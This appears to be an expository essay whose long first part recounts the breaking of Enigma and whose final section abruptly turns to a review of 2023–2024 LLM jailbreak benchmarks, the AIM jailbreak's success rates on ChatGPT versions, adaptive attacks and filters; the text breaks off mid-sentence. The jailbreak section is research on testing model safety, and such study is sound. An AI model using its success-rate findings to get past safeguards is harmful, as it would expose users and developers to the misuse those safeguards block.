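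Three females with the same letter did not occur every day either. If a network sent 100 messages in a day, it would produce about 12 females, and some letter would come up three times on only about one day in four. With twice the traffic, this would happen on about five days in six. Welchman, drawing on Rejewski's accounts, says the machines worked reasonably well until the extra cables made them ineffective. He thought later writers had greatly exaggerated the machines' importance.

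### Two series out of sixty

The sheets needed no assumption about cables, but they took much longer to make. Rejewski and his colleagues cut the holes with razor blades, alongside their daily work. A full set had six series of 26 sheets, or 156 sheets with roughly 156,000 holes in total. They had probably done part of the research already, because the cyclometer cards recorded all the cycle lengths, including one-letter cycles.

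The Poles had finished two series by 15 December 1938, when the Germans introduced wheels IV and V. The Poles soon recovered the new wheels' wiring through the SD's messages, but with 60 wheel orders they now needed 60 series, or 1,560 sheets with about 1.5 million holes. At that autumn's pace, the missing 58 series would have taken around six years.

Rejewski calls this "a change in the quantity but not in the quality" of the work. The new reflector of 1937 had spoiled every card in the catalogue, but the new wheels did not make any existing hole wrong. The two finished series remained correct for their two wheel orders, and anyone with enough time and paper could make the others by the same method.

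For the moment, however, the Poles could read very little army and air force traffic. Rejewski writes that they could read it only when all three wheels in the machine were old ones, about one day in ten. Welchman says they could read it only when the machine used one of the two wheel orders for which they had sheets, or one day in thirty. The bomby may explain the difference, since they covered all six old wheel orders, though less reliably as the number of cables rose.

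Extending the bomby to the new wheels would have been expensive as well. Welchman reckons that the Poles would have needed 54 more machines. They could instead have run the existing six ten times over with different wheels, but at two hours a run that would have taken 20 hours for each attempt. Even this required many copies of the new wheels, and the factory had supplied only a few. (The memoir says that each bomba needed 36 pairs. Since a bomba held six sets of wheels, 36 looks more like the total for all six machines.)

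The last key the Poles broke before the war was for 6 July 1939. They found it on 26 August, seven weeks later.

### Production at Bletchley Park

On 25 and 26 July 1939, the Poles met French and British codebreakers near Warsaw and shared everything they knew. They gave each ally a replica Enigma and explained the sheets. Rejewski says the Poles learned nothing in return, because neither ally had the wiring of the wheels. Five weeks later Germany invaded Poland. The Cipher Bureau destroyed its equipment and most of its files before and during the evacuation. The three mathematicians travelled through Romania to France, where they resumed work in a castle outside Paris.

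The British had the staff to make the sheets on the necessary scale. John Jeffreys, a Cambridge mathematician, directed the work in a building at Bletchley Park called the Cottage, where Dilly Knox led the research on Enigma. Knox told few people about the sheets. He had sent Welchman to another building to study call signs, and in October Welchman thought of the sheets independently. Jeffreys was already having them punched, and Knox was furious when Welchman hurried over to explain the idea. Nobody told Welchman that the idea was Polish, and for decades he called the sheets Jeffreys sheets.

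The episode was still useful, because Welchman now knew that Bletchley Park would probably soon be reading many Enigma messages, and he began to plan for the interceptors, clerks and intelligence officers this would require. He calculated that with 60 wheel orders a search would take 780 stacks on average, half of the possible 1,560, and expected a team to finish in less than half a day. He also saw that only two networks, which he called Red and Blue, produced enough intercepted traffic for the method.

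According to *Zygalski sheets* (Bruton, McCarthy and Turing, 2022), people at Bletchley Park also tried cutting the holes with razor blades, until they got a machine to do it. They made two complete sets, one for themselves and one for the Poles in France, with 3,120 sheets and about three million holes in all. The first set was ready in late December 1939. Part of the second went to France on 28 December, and the work ended on 7 January 1940. Alan Turing took the remaining sheets to the Poles that month.

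No original Zygalski sheet survives, Polish or British, and neither does any picture from the time, so the shape of the holes has to be inferred. Rejewski's drawing, made some 30 years later, has round holes. Bruton and colleagues prefer square ones, partly because round holes are hard to cut with a razor blade and partly because of a story about Turing. At a farewell supper, Zygalski asked him why the little squares on the British sheets had such an odd size, about eight and a half millimetres, and Turing laughed and said that it was a third of an inch. The razor blade argument seems better, since in Welchman's version of the story Zygalski may have been asking about the squares of the grid and not about the holes.

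### The first wartime keys

On 17 January 1940 the Poles broke their first wartime key, which was almost 12 weeks old. It was the 28 October 1939 key for Green, the British name for the network of the German army's administrative centres. On 19 January the Poles broke the Green key for 6 January. Bletchley Park broke one of the October keys at about the same time.

Gwido Langer, the head of the Polish Cipher Bureau, kept a list of the keys that the two groups broke and exchanged, which Welchman analysed in his 1986 article. The list contains 126 keys, dating from July 1939 to June 1940, and about 83 per cent of them came from Bletchley Park. The three Poles, who also had to decipher the messages, broke the other 21. The list covers some weeks after the sheets had stopped working, so not all the keys on it were found with the sheets.

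Keys for January 1940 usually reached the list at least ten days after the day they were for, and one took 43 days. Keys for April usually took one day. Some of this improvement came from faster communication, because Bletchley Park's results had to reach France before Langer could record them, and the two groups probably had no direct teleprinter link until late March or early April. But Bletchley Park was also breaking keys much more regularly. From 8 April, the day before Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, it read the Red network almost every day. The campaign probably helped by producing more messages, and so more females. Even so, the codebreakers could not start stacking each day until enough females had come in.

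## The procedure change of May 1940 and the methods that survived it

Under the new procedure, operators on almost all army and air force networks typed the message key only once, so the indicator shrank from six letters to three. The operator who sent KIE SPE SNT would have sent only KIE SPE. Females could no longer occur on these networks, because a female requires the machine to encipher the same letter twice. An indicator such as SPS could still contain a repeat, but its two S's would stand for the first and third letters of the message key, which were unrelated.

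The sheets were as accurate as before, but without females the codebreakers could not work out which sheets to use or where to lay them.

### Why new sheets could not help

No catalogue of the three remaining letters could have replaced the sheets, provided that operators chose their message keys at random. The proof is short. Take any daily key and the starting position KIE, and call the machine's swaps at the first three keystrokes A, B and C. Because they only swap letters in pairs, exactly one message key comes out as SPE, namely A(S), B(P), C(E). If the operator is equally likely to pick any of the 17,576 message keys, then for every daily key

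$$P(\text{SPE} \mid \text{daily key}) = \frac{1}{26^3} = \frac{1}{17{,}576}$$

Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{daily key} \mid \text{SPE}) = \frac{\frac{1}{17{,}576} \times P(\text{daily key})}{\frac{1}{17{,}576}} = P(\text{daily key})$$

Seeing the indicator does not make any daily key more likely than it was before. Seeing a thousand indicators would not help either, if the operators chose each message key independently. This is true whatever equipment the codebreaker uses, including a modern computer.

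The same argument fails for double encipherment. Each daily key allows only 17,576 of the 308,915,776 possible six-letter indicators, one for each message key, and different daily keys allow different ones. A wrong daily key therefore has only about a 1 in 17,576 chance of being compatible with a given indicator. With five wheels and ten cables there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ daily keys, and in principle five indicators would have eliminated almost all of them. Nobody could test that many keys in 1940, so the sheets used only the small part of this information that showed up as females, whereas the new procedure removed all of the information.

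Gaj and Orłowski (2003), in *Facts and Myths of Enigma*, point out that the Germans could even have sent the message key in clear. Modern ciphers often use a random starting value that anyone may see. Rejewski also thought the Germans would have been better off not enciphering the key. However, an eavesdropper could then have picked out messages with neighbouring message keys, which Różycki's clock method needed.

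The proof assumes that operators choose a starting position that reveals nothing about the daily key, and a message key that is random even to someone who has seen the starting position. It covers only the indicator, not the message, which was in German and far from random. Bletchley Park could read the traffic again because operators broke both assumptions, and later because it could guess parts of the text.

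### Four changes compared

The Germans had spoiled the codebreakers' catalogues before, but never so completely.

| Change | State of the existing catalogue | What the codebreakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra wheels, December 1938 | Correct, but for only 2 of 60 wheel orders | More sheets of the same kind |
| New reflector, November 1937 | Wrong on every card | The same measurements again, on the new wiring |
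| Operators choose the starting position, September 1938 | Useless, because nobody could collect the cycles it listed | A catalogue of something else that the repetition still revealed |
| Message key typed once, May 1940 | Correct, but with no females to look up | Information from outside a random indicator |

After the Germans introduced the new reflector and the extra wheels, the codebreakers knew what to do and lacked only time and staff. In September 1938 the Poles needed a new idea, and they found one because operators still typed the message key twice, a repetition the Germans dropped in May 1940.

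The effort each change took the Germans bore no relation to the damage it did to codebreaking. They had to supply new reflectors and wheels for their machines, whereas the 1940 change needed only an instruction. It also saved three keystrokes per message, but receivers could no longer check whether the message key had arrived correctly.

### The date and the Norwegian exception

The sources give four dates for the change. The chronology in *The History of Hut 6* appears to put it at 30 April 1940, Crypto Cellar and Copeland give 1 May, and Gaj and Orłowski give 10 May, the day Germany attacked in the west. In 1986, Welchman argued for 15 May.

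Welchman had some evidence for this. Langer's list of broken keys has entries for the first two weeks of May, then none until 20 May. Welchman took this gap to be the time Hut 6 needed to recover from the change. He added that the Germans seemed to like making major changes on the fifteenth of the month, as they had in September and December 1938.

But according to Copeland, the sheets still worked on Yellow, a key the German services shared in the Norwegian campaign, because it kept the old procedure until it went out of use on 14 May. Langer did not record which network each key belonged to, so the keys for early May may all have been Yellow. If so, the gap marks the end of Yellow rather than the change of procedure. Welchman did not remember a separate network for Norway and called Yellow a puzzle, which may be why he thought the regular breaks were of Red, the air force's main operational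 key.

This makes 1 May the best date. The official chronology differs by a day, but this hardly matters because daily keys changed at midnight and a writer could put the change on either side of it. The 10 May date probably comes from the invasion, which began that day. Welchman's memory that the change followed the invasion also makes sense, because the codebreakers lost their last use for the sheets four days after it began.

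It also changes the estimated length of the interruption. Welchman thought Hut 6 had lost Red for only five days. If Red changed on 1 May and Hut 6 broke it again on 20 May, the interruption lasted 19 days, including the first ten days of the campaign in the west.

Why the Germans made the change is less clear. Neither Welchman nor Gaj and Orłowski give a German reason. Gaj and Orłowski write that German cryptologists never believed, before or during the war, that anyone could have broken Enigma. If so, the Germans were not reacting to a discovery. Yellow points the same way, because they would hardly have left a network on the old procedure in the middle of a campaign if they had known about the sheets. (Getting new instructions to units in Norway may simply have been difficult.)

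The Germans had not been very curious about foreign codebreakers either. *Der Fall Wicher* describes how cryptanalysts from the German high command visited their Czech counterparts in Prague in 1938. The senior visitor had instructions not to question the Czechs in detail, but they disclosed their work anyway, which included reading a German army hand cipher. A routine tightening of procedure therefore seems the most likely explanation for the change in May 1940, but that is a guess.

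### The Herivel tip

John Herivel joined Hut 6 on 29 January 1940, when the sheets were not yet producing many keys. He kept thinking about other ways to break Enigma. One evening in early February, at his lodgings, he imagined a German operator preparing the first message of the day. According to Welchman, a method suddenly occurred to him, and his colleagues saw its value the next morning.

It concerned what happened just after midnight, when the daily key changed:

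1. The operator took the wheels for the new day and turned the ring on each until the prescribed letter stood against a mark on the wheel. A clip then held the ring in place.
2. The operator put the wheels into the machine, usually in much the same orientation each time, so that the windows showed the ring settings or letters close to them.
3. The procedure now called for a random starting position. A lazy or hurried operator left the wheels where they were, or moved them a place or two.
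4. The operator sent these three letters in clear at the head of the first message.

Suppose the ring settings for the day were G, M and T. One careless operator might send GMT as the starting position and another GNS, while careful operators would send letters from all over the alphabet. The codebreakers plotted the starting positions of the day's first messages on a lettered grid called the Herivel Square and looked for a cluster.

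Four careless operators out of 20 could reveal the ring settings, at least roughly, because a cluster of four starting positions would rarely occur by chance. Two random starting positions lie within two places of each other on all three wheels with probability (5/26)³, or about 0.7 per cent. If all 20 operators chose at random, any one position would have three others this close to it on fewer than one day in a hundred. If each letter was right to within one place, 27 of the 17,576 possible ring settings remained.

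The tip was of no use for three months because the clusters did not appear until May, when the Germans were advancing through France and, Welchman supposes, operators were under unprecedented pressure. The starting position then revealed something about the daily key, contrary to the proof's first assumption.

Dermot Turing (2018), in *The Poles and Enigma after 1940*, describes the tip differently, saying that the operator used the position at which the wheels had stopped after the previous message. Operators did do this, but the habit belongs with the cillies. Welchman's version, which draws on Herivel's memories, is probably right.

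### Cillies

Cillies exposed message keys, some of which could simply be guessed. As Turing explains, an operator might split a six-letter word such as HITLER between the starting position and the message key. Anyone who saw HIT in clear could guess that the three enciphered letters stood for LER. Other operators used neighbouring letters on the keyboard, such as QWERTZ, which could be guessed in the same way.

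Operators also gave message keys away by failing to turn the wheels between messages. Copeland reports that some enciphered the next message key at the position where the previous message had ended, or very near it. In an invented example, an operator chooses ULI, a German nickname, as the message key and types a text of 88 letters. The right-hand wheel makes three full turns and ten more steps, from I to S. The middle wheel moves three or four times, from L to O or P, depending on which wheel is on the right, and the left-hand wheel stays at U.

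If the operator then leaves the wheels alone, the next message will have UOS or UPS as its starting position, in clear. If it is UPS, a codebreaker who has counted the 88 letters can work backwards. The right-hand letter was certainly I and the middle one was L or M, so the message key was ULI or UMI, and only ULI is a name. ULI also narrows down the wheel order. Of the three original wheels, only wheel I, which moves its neighbour between Q and R, would have moved the middle wheel four times.

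*The History of Hut 6* distinguishes several sorts of cilli, including "pronounceables", "keyboards" and "nearnesses". In 1942 one SS station was famous for using the key AAA, ten years after Rejewski had guessed that operators would choose such keys. On 30 December 1942 the message keys for successive parts of some long SS messages were PRO, SIT, NEU, JAH and then R with two filler letters, spelling "Prosit Neujahr", German for "happy new year".

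(Welchman misspelled cillies as "sillies" in his 1982 book and later admitted that his account of how they worked was "quite wrong". Gaj and Orłowski, who cite the book, describe the error as using the same three letters for the starting position and the message key.)

A guessed message key gave the codebreaker three plain letters and their cipher equivalents, at known places after a known window position. The codebreaker still needed the ring settings, wheel order and plugboard to complete the daily key. The Herivel tip gave approximate ring settings, leaving 27 to try with each of the 60 wheel orders. That made 1,620 combinations out of more than a million, and fewer if the cillies had also given clues to the wheel order.

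The codebreaker could set up each combination and see whether any plugboard would turn the guessed message keys into the indicators. Suppose U came out as D at the first keystroke. If the codebreaker assumed that U had no cable, the wheels turned U into some letter, say F, and a cable had to join F to D. Another cilli from the same day might require a cable between F and K. No plugboard could have both, so the assumption was wrong. Once every assumption about U had failed, the codebreaker could rule out the combination.

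Hut 6 used these methods to read Red again from 20 May, sometimes faster than before. With the sheets, it had to wait for enough females, whereas the Herivel tip used the first messages after midnight. Welchman recalled that the night shift could sometimes find the key before 8 a.m. More than a third of the keys for 20 to 31 May reached Langer's list on the day they were for, compared with only one of the keys for the first two weeks of May.

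### Networks that gave away more, or less

Some German units also gave away their plugboard settings. From the winter of 1939–40, the air force sent weather reports to aircraft in a three-letter code, which it disguised by swapping pairs of letters. The codebreakers discovered that these swaps matched the plugboard connections in that day's Enigma key. The Poles in France knew a "Knox method" that began by breaking the weather code, which was not difficult. The Herivel tip then gave the ring settings, and a study of the indicators gave the wheel order. Welchman learned of the method from Tadeusz Lisicki, who had corresponded with Rejewski. Welchman complained that Knox had apparently told the Poles about it but not Hut 6.

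The SS made the same mistake in 1942. Several stations used a simple figure code to report the daily numbers of prisoners in concentration camps. According to *The History of Hut 6*, the SS made the code by writing the digits 1 to 0 above the letters of the first five plugboard pairs. Anyone who solved the figures therefore had half the plugboard for an SS key that Hut 6 called Orange. From May 1942 to January 1943, Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month. At the end of January the SS moved the reports from radio to landlines, and the average fell to seven days a month over the next seven months.

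T.G.D., the key of the Security Police, was probably the SD network that the Poles had read before the war through its old indicators. The history calls it one of Hut 6's "classic mysteries" because Hut 6 never broke it during the war and, so far as anyone knew, it never produced a cilli. Turing found an explanation in a Polish report of about 1940: the rules for indicators ruled out cillies, and the text was hard to guess because it switched between code and plain German. T.G.D. is the nearest thing to a test of the proof in practice, because its operators used the same kind of machine as everyone else but followed stricter rules.

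### Cribs and the British bombe

Hand methods depended on how careless the operators were each day. Alan Turing's bombe used the text of the messages instead. The British had begun work on it in 1939, before the sheets failed.

The codebreakers started from a crib. Gaj and Orłowski list several sources: full titles of senders and receivers, routine reports that there was nothing to report, weather forecasts, and messages the Germans had sent on two networks. Once the codebreakers had broken one network's key, they had the text of the message on the other. Hut 6 found an unusual crib in the autumn of 1942. Weather reports on Orange ended with the times of sunrise and sunset in Kraków, which the codebreakers could calculate from the Nautical Almanac. This gave them about 50 letters of text.

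They then had to find where the crib belonged in the cipher text. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so any position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the cipher text was wrong. A 20-letter crib has a (25/26)²⁰ chance, about 46 per cent, of passing this check at a wrong position, so the check alone would rule out more than half the wrong positions.

The bombe looked for wheel positions at which the crib could have produced the cipher text with some plugboard or other. Its main idea was to use loops. Suppose the crib and cipher text pair E with K at the 3rd letter, K with N at the 7th, and N with E at the 12th. For a given wheel order and position, the test runs as follows:

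1. Assume that a cable joins E to A.
2. At the 3rd letter the wheels turn A into, say, Q. A cable must therefore join K to Q.
3. At the 7th letter they turn Q into, say, D, so a cable must join N to D.
4. At the 12th letter they must turn D back into A. If they turn it into F instead, E would need cables to both A and F, which is impossible.

The argument does not require anyone to know the plugboard in advance. If S stands for the plugboard's swaps and W₃, W₇ and W₁₂ for what the wheels and reflector do at the three places, it amounts to

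$$S(E) = W_{12}\,W_7\,W_3\,S(E)$$

so the three W's together must leave the plugboard partner of E unchanged. For a wrong position, any one of the 26 possible partners (counting E itself, for no cable) passes with a probability of about 1/26 for each loop. With c loops through E, the number of false solutions for one wheel order is therefore about

$$26^3 \times 26 \times \left(\frac{1}{26}\right)^c = 26^{\,4-c}$$

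Three loops leave about 26 false solutions and four leave about one, which a clerk could check on a replica Enigma.

The bombe followed the consequences of one assumption electrically, because trying 26 partners one after another at every position would have been slow. A wrong assumption usually gave E a second partner, which led to a third, and so on until the current had reached all 26 possibilities. The machine could then reject the position at once. If the current did not reach them all, the machine stopped so that someone could check the position.

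Welchman's diagonal board used the fact that a cable between E and A also joins A to E. Every conclusion about one letter was therefore also a conclusion about another, even if that other letter was outside any loop. This produced more contradictions from the same crib, so the codebreakers needed fewer loops.

None of this involved the indicator. The crib fixed the distances between the places to be tested, and the bombe searched all 17,576 wheel positions for the one where the text began. Afterwards, the codebreakers could use the indicator to help find the ring settings, which they needed to read the day's other messages. With the correct ring settings, the indicator had to decipher to a message key that matched the wheel position from the bombe. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns only what the indicator reveals by itself.

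According to Gaj and Orłowski, the bombe's main advantage was that it did not depend on a procedure the Germans kept changing, and its main weakness was that the crib, the guessed plaintext it relied on, could be wrong. Cribs also stopped working over time. By 1943 the weather reports from Kraków no longer gave the times of sunrise and sunset. *The History of Hut 6* remarks that "all cribs are mortal", and Bletchley Park had a Crib Room to look for new ones. The bombe was also slow. One machine took about 15 minutes for each wheel order, or 15 hours for all 60. The British eventually built about 210 bombes.

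### When the first bombe arrived

Sources give dates for the first bombe ranging from March 1940 to October 1941. According to Crypto Cellar, it entered service in March 1940. Gaj and Orłowski date the use of bombes from October 1941 in their text but from May 1940 in their timetable. F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, gave August 1940 in one place and the end of May in another. Welchman accepted August as possible but thought the machines had not become effective before September.

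October 1941 is too late, since Hut 6 could already use eight to twelve bombes that August. The end-of-May date appears to rest on a mistake about Red. Hinsley attributed the return of regular breaks to the arrival of the bombes, but Welchman, who had helped with the breaking during the crisis, insisted that Hut 6 had done it by hand. The chronology in *The History of Hut 6* supports Welchman. It lists Red as "broken regularly by hand" before it lists, probably under August, the arrival of the first bombe and the "beginning of cribbery".

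The two remaining dates, March and August, may refer to different machines, an early one built to Turing's original design and a later one with the diagonal board, though Crypto Cellar credits the March machine to both men. Either way, the bombe was not how Hut 6 got back into Red in May. Hut 6 depended on careless operators for about three months, and during that time it collected the deciphered messages that it later used for cribs.

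### What remained of the sheets

Welchman thought the most lasting product of the sheets was the organisation that Bletchley Park had built to use them. By early 1940 Hut 6 worked round the clock and was in constant telephone contact with the main listening station at Chatham. Chatham teleprinted a register to Hut 6 that gave the unenciphered opening of each message and the first six letters after it. Until May the codebreakers searched this register for females. After that they searched it for Herivel tips and cillies, and later they used it to decide which messages they wanted in full for the bombes.

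The sheets had also made it possible to recruit people. Welchman argues that without the prospect of success they offered, Hut 6 would not have had Herivel in January 1940, and perhaps nobody else would have thought of the tip. The early breaks persuaded the army and air force intelligence chiefs to support expansion. Welchman had planned much of this organisation himself and was not a neutral judge of it, but later figures show how far it grew. Langer lists 126 keys for the whole period of cooperation with the Poles. *The History of Hut 6* records 79 breaks in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of 1944.

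Accounts differ on how much the Polish methods contributed after May 1940. The historian Władysław Kozaczuk and his translator, Christopher Kasparek, held that the Poles had thought of virtually all the major British techniques first. Deavours called this simply untrue and wrote that Polish methods were not particularly useful after the change. Welchman agreed that the bombe's central ideas were British. Lisicki confirmed to him that Rejewski had known nothing of the loops or the diagonal board, and that the one Polish idea in the bombe was to drive several sets of Enigma wheels together through all their positions. Copeland sees a stronger connection and calls the bombe a radical redesign of the Polish bomba.

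Hinsley concluded that without the Polish contribution the first bombe would have come in January 1941 instead of May 1940. Welchman called this "utter nonsense". He thought that without the Poles the British would probably have considered Enigma hopeless unless they captured a machine, and would have had little reason to pay for a bombe. Copeland notes that the British captured several machines in Norway in May 1940, which would have given them the wiring of the wheels. They would have learned the wiring just as the sheets became useless, but without the staff and experience Hut 6 had gained by using the sheets. So the disagreement is partly about how quickly Britain could have built such an organisation from nothing.

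The hand methods and the bombe both needed the wiring, so it remained essential even when the indicators changed. The Poles had worked out the wiring of all five wheels and of the reflector introduced in 1937, which the Germans used until the end of the war. After France fell, the Poles worked at a château in the unoccupied south with one usable replica Enigma and no bombes. Turing thinks it unlikely that they obtained significant results from German Enigma there, although they could have used cillies and the Herivel tip. They mostly broke hand ciphers.

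## Fixed jailbreak collections, 2023 and 2024, and why they lose force

Researchers began publishing jailbreak test sets in 2023, and within months some of the best-known jailbreaks had stopped working. Newer models have since replaced the ones those jailbreaks targeted, but several of the test sets are still in use. The results from 2023 and 2024 also help separate the reasons a stored prompt fails, only some of which make a model safer.

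### What the early sets stored

A finished jailbreak usually combines a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email, with wording intended to stop the model refusing it. The request remains reasonable to test on any new model, but the wording may work on one version and fail on the next. An archive of finished jailbreaks can therefore become outdated while a list of requests remains useful, although people call both jailbreak benchmarks.

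AdvBench, introduced alongside an automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is mainly a list of requests. It has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings, texts the tester tries to make the model produce. A language model wrote the instructions, and many are near-duplicates. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 520 instructions and found that 24 asked how to make a bomb. A model that learned to refuse this one request could improve its score by almost five percentage points.

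Souly and colleagues made their own set, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests in six categories. They kept only requests that the latest models from the major developers refused. The answers also had to be easy to check, so they chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful requests, which it calls "behaviours", 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. A hundred of the text requests come with background material, which makes the answers hard to find with a search engine. HarmBench also includes programs that turn each request into attack prompts, so a tester can generate new prompts for a new model, at least until the attack methods become outdated.

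*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. It also archives the jailbreak prompts that attackers used against named models, with the replies and the judge's verdicts. Other researchers can use the archive to check a published result, but running the same prompts on a later model measures only whether jailbreaks found for an old model also work on the new one.

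StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench were meant to improve on AdvBench, and both reuse some of its requests. StrongREJECT remained in use in 2025, when Angell, Brinkmann and He combined its 313 requests with 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues complain that the common sets have only 100 to 500 prompts and welcome larger ones such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. HarmBench has no clear successor yet, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as especially valuable. The archived prompts in JailbreakBench are the most outdated. To learn how vulnerable a current model is, testers have to attack it directly or use a benchmark whose makers keep it updated.

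### One jailbreak on two versions of ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made an early before-and-after measurement. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and put each question to each version twice, once as it stood and once inside a jailbreak called AIM. This handwritten prompt had the most user votes on a website that collected ChatGPT jailbreaks. Because automatic judging was difficult, the researchers labelled all the replies by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered directly:

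| Version | Question alone | Question with AIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

With AIM, GPT-4's rate fell by 47 percentage points, far more than chance could explain with 100 questions. The changes in GPT-3.5 were small enough to be chance. (If nothing had changed, a gap as large as the one between 100 and 96 would still turn up about one time in eight.)

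GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions without a jailbreak, so at least part of the fall probably came from general reluctance rather than a defence against AIM. The share of harmless opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. AIM still had some effect in June, when it raised GPT-4's answer rate from 5 to 31 per cent.

Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. They also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for an answer in a particular format, it complied exactly in 99.5 per cent of cases in March and 0.5 per cent in June. A handwritten jailbreak consists largely of instructions, so it may fail simply because the model follows instructions less closely. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a stronger safety layer.

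Chao and colleagues tried AIM with their 100 requests on two later versions, GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and GPT-4 from January 2024, and it failed every time. They think OpenAI probably patched it because it was so popular. AIM still worked for 90 per cent of the requests on Vicuna, an open model whose published weights do not change.

Yet an adaptive attack on the same two OpenAI versions succeeded for 93 per cent of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 78 per cent on GPT-4. Someone who tested only AIM would have concluded that both models were safe.

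### Why a stored jailbreak stops working

A developer can train a model on published jailbreaks so that it learns to refuse them. Chao and colleagues offered their archive for this purpose. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent it for HarmBench by setting aside 100 behaviours for development and asking people not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410. Researchers who submit results can follow that rule, but it cannot keep a public list out of the web text that developers train on.

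One stored set of jailbreaks became much less effective soon after publication. A program had found these nonsensical suffixes by working on Vicuna, and they had succeeded for 47 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues retested them on 5 June 2024, after releasing their archive, and found a success rate of about 5 per cent on the GPT models. They suspect safety patches, and the timing suggests that publication was the cause. But this is a single case, and the change need not have involved training. The original test used a date-stamped version of GPT-3.5, which should stay the same, so if the retest used that version too, a new filter outside the model would be a better explanation than training.

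Training on a list should help against the listed prompts and close variants. Its effect on other attacks depends on how varied the list is and what the model learns from it. *HarmBench* describes a more demanding method, in which an automated attack keeps revising its prompts against the model during training. Mazeika and colleagues report that this made the model much more robust against a wide range of attacks. A fixed list can't train a model this way, because its prompts don't change as the model learns.

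Users of jailbreaks adapted too. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions of one popular family of handwritten prompts, and attributes the older versions' lower success rates to OpenAI recognising and banning them. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts. The comparison does not follow any one prompt over time, so the newer versions may have been better from the start. Either way, blocking the old versions had not protected the model against the newest one.

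Contamination can affect requests as well as jailbreaks. If a model learns to refuse the exact requests in AdvBench, even a new jailbreak may fail on them, and the set will make the model look safer than it is. The problem can spread to newer sets because they often borrow from older ones. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 public safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older sets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it.

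Contaminated requests should be harder to jailbreak than new ones. Chao and colleagues compared the sources and found fairly similar success rates, with the new requests having the lower rate in many cases. They put this down to differences in topic. The comparison therefore showed no clear sign of contamination in early 2024, though the groups were too small to rule it out.

#### Filters

A filter may recognise the wording of a jailbreak or the harmful content of the request. The difference is visible in the results that *JailbreakBench* gives for Vicuna. One filter blocked text that a language model found improbable. The other deleted parts of the prompt and had a second model check what remained for harmful content. The researchers had collected all the jailbreaks beforehand, on Vicuna without a filter:

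| Stored jailbreaks | No filter | Filter for improbable text | Filter for harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical suffixes | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| AIM | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Prompts written by another language model | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| Prompts from the adaptive attack | 89% | 88% | 24% |

The filter for improbable text stopped almost all the nonsensical suffixes and hardly anything else. A test set of only such suffixes would have shown a large improvement, even though readable jailbreaks still worked as well as before. The filter for harmful content helped against all four kinds of jailbreak and would probably stop some unseen ones too. But Chao and colleagues stress that the attack success rates measured against it are a minimum, because no attacker had a chance to adapt to it.

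Training may also teach a model to react to jailbreak wording. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks made for Vicuna on three models from Meta's Llama series. The jailbreaks succeeded 28 per cent of the time on average, while the same questions without any jailbreak succeeded 31 to 39 per cent of the time. The plain rates are high because the 160 questions include fairly mild ones, such as those about political campaigning. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may detect unusual features of jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks may instead have made the answers worse, which Souly and colleagues found to be common.

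#### General safety training and unrelated changes

Better safety training can make a model recognise a harmful purpose however someone words the request. This should make unseen jailbreaks less successful as well as stored ones, so detecting the improvement requires testing both.

Chu and colleagues did something close to this by repeating their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. They saw GPT-3.5 change sharply on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI moved it to a new version. A later revision of *Robustness Over Time* (2023) also records an update that day. Handwritten jailbreaks and most of those that disguise the request largely stopped working. Three methods that generate new prompts automatically, two of them by learning from the model's replies, stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 changed little over the same period. Chu and colleagues attribute the GPT-3.5 result to better safety alignment,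 but the improvement seems to have been mostly against attacks that were already well known.

A change with no safety purpose can also break a stored jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the same small Llama model in several reasonable set-ups. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time with the system message and format that Meta recommends, 71 per cent when they stored the weights at lower precision, and 47 per cent without the system message. They reran the attack in each set-up, and a fixed prompt may be even more sensitive because it cannot adjust. A developer who changes such details for cost or style may accidentally disable some jailbreaks, and a later change may make them work again.

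Fixed tests of other abilities have the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on programming problems, the share of its answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. The code itself had improved, but the June version had started to put formatting marks around it. With the marks removed, 70 per cent of the June answers were correct, compared with 52 per cent in March.

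Finally, some of the apparent decline may come from changes in how testers measure success. Many early studies used a judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal. Souly and colleagues compared such a judge with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that it scored replies 0.48 too high on average. Their own judge was only 0.01 too high. It uses a language model to rate each reply as follows:

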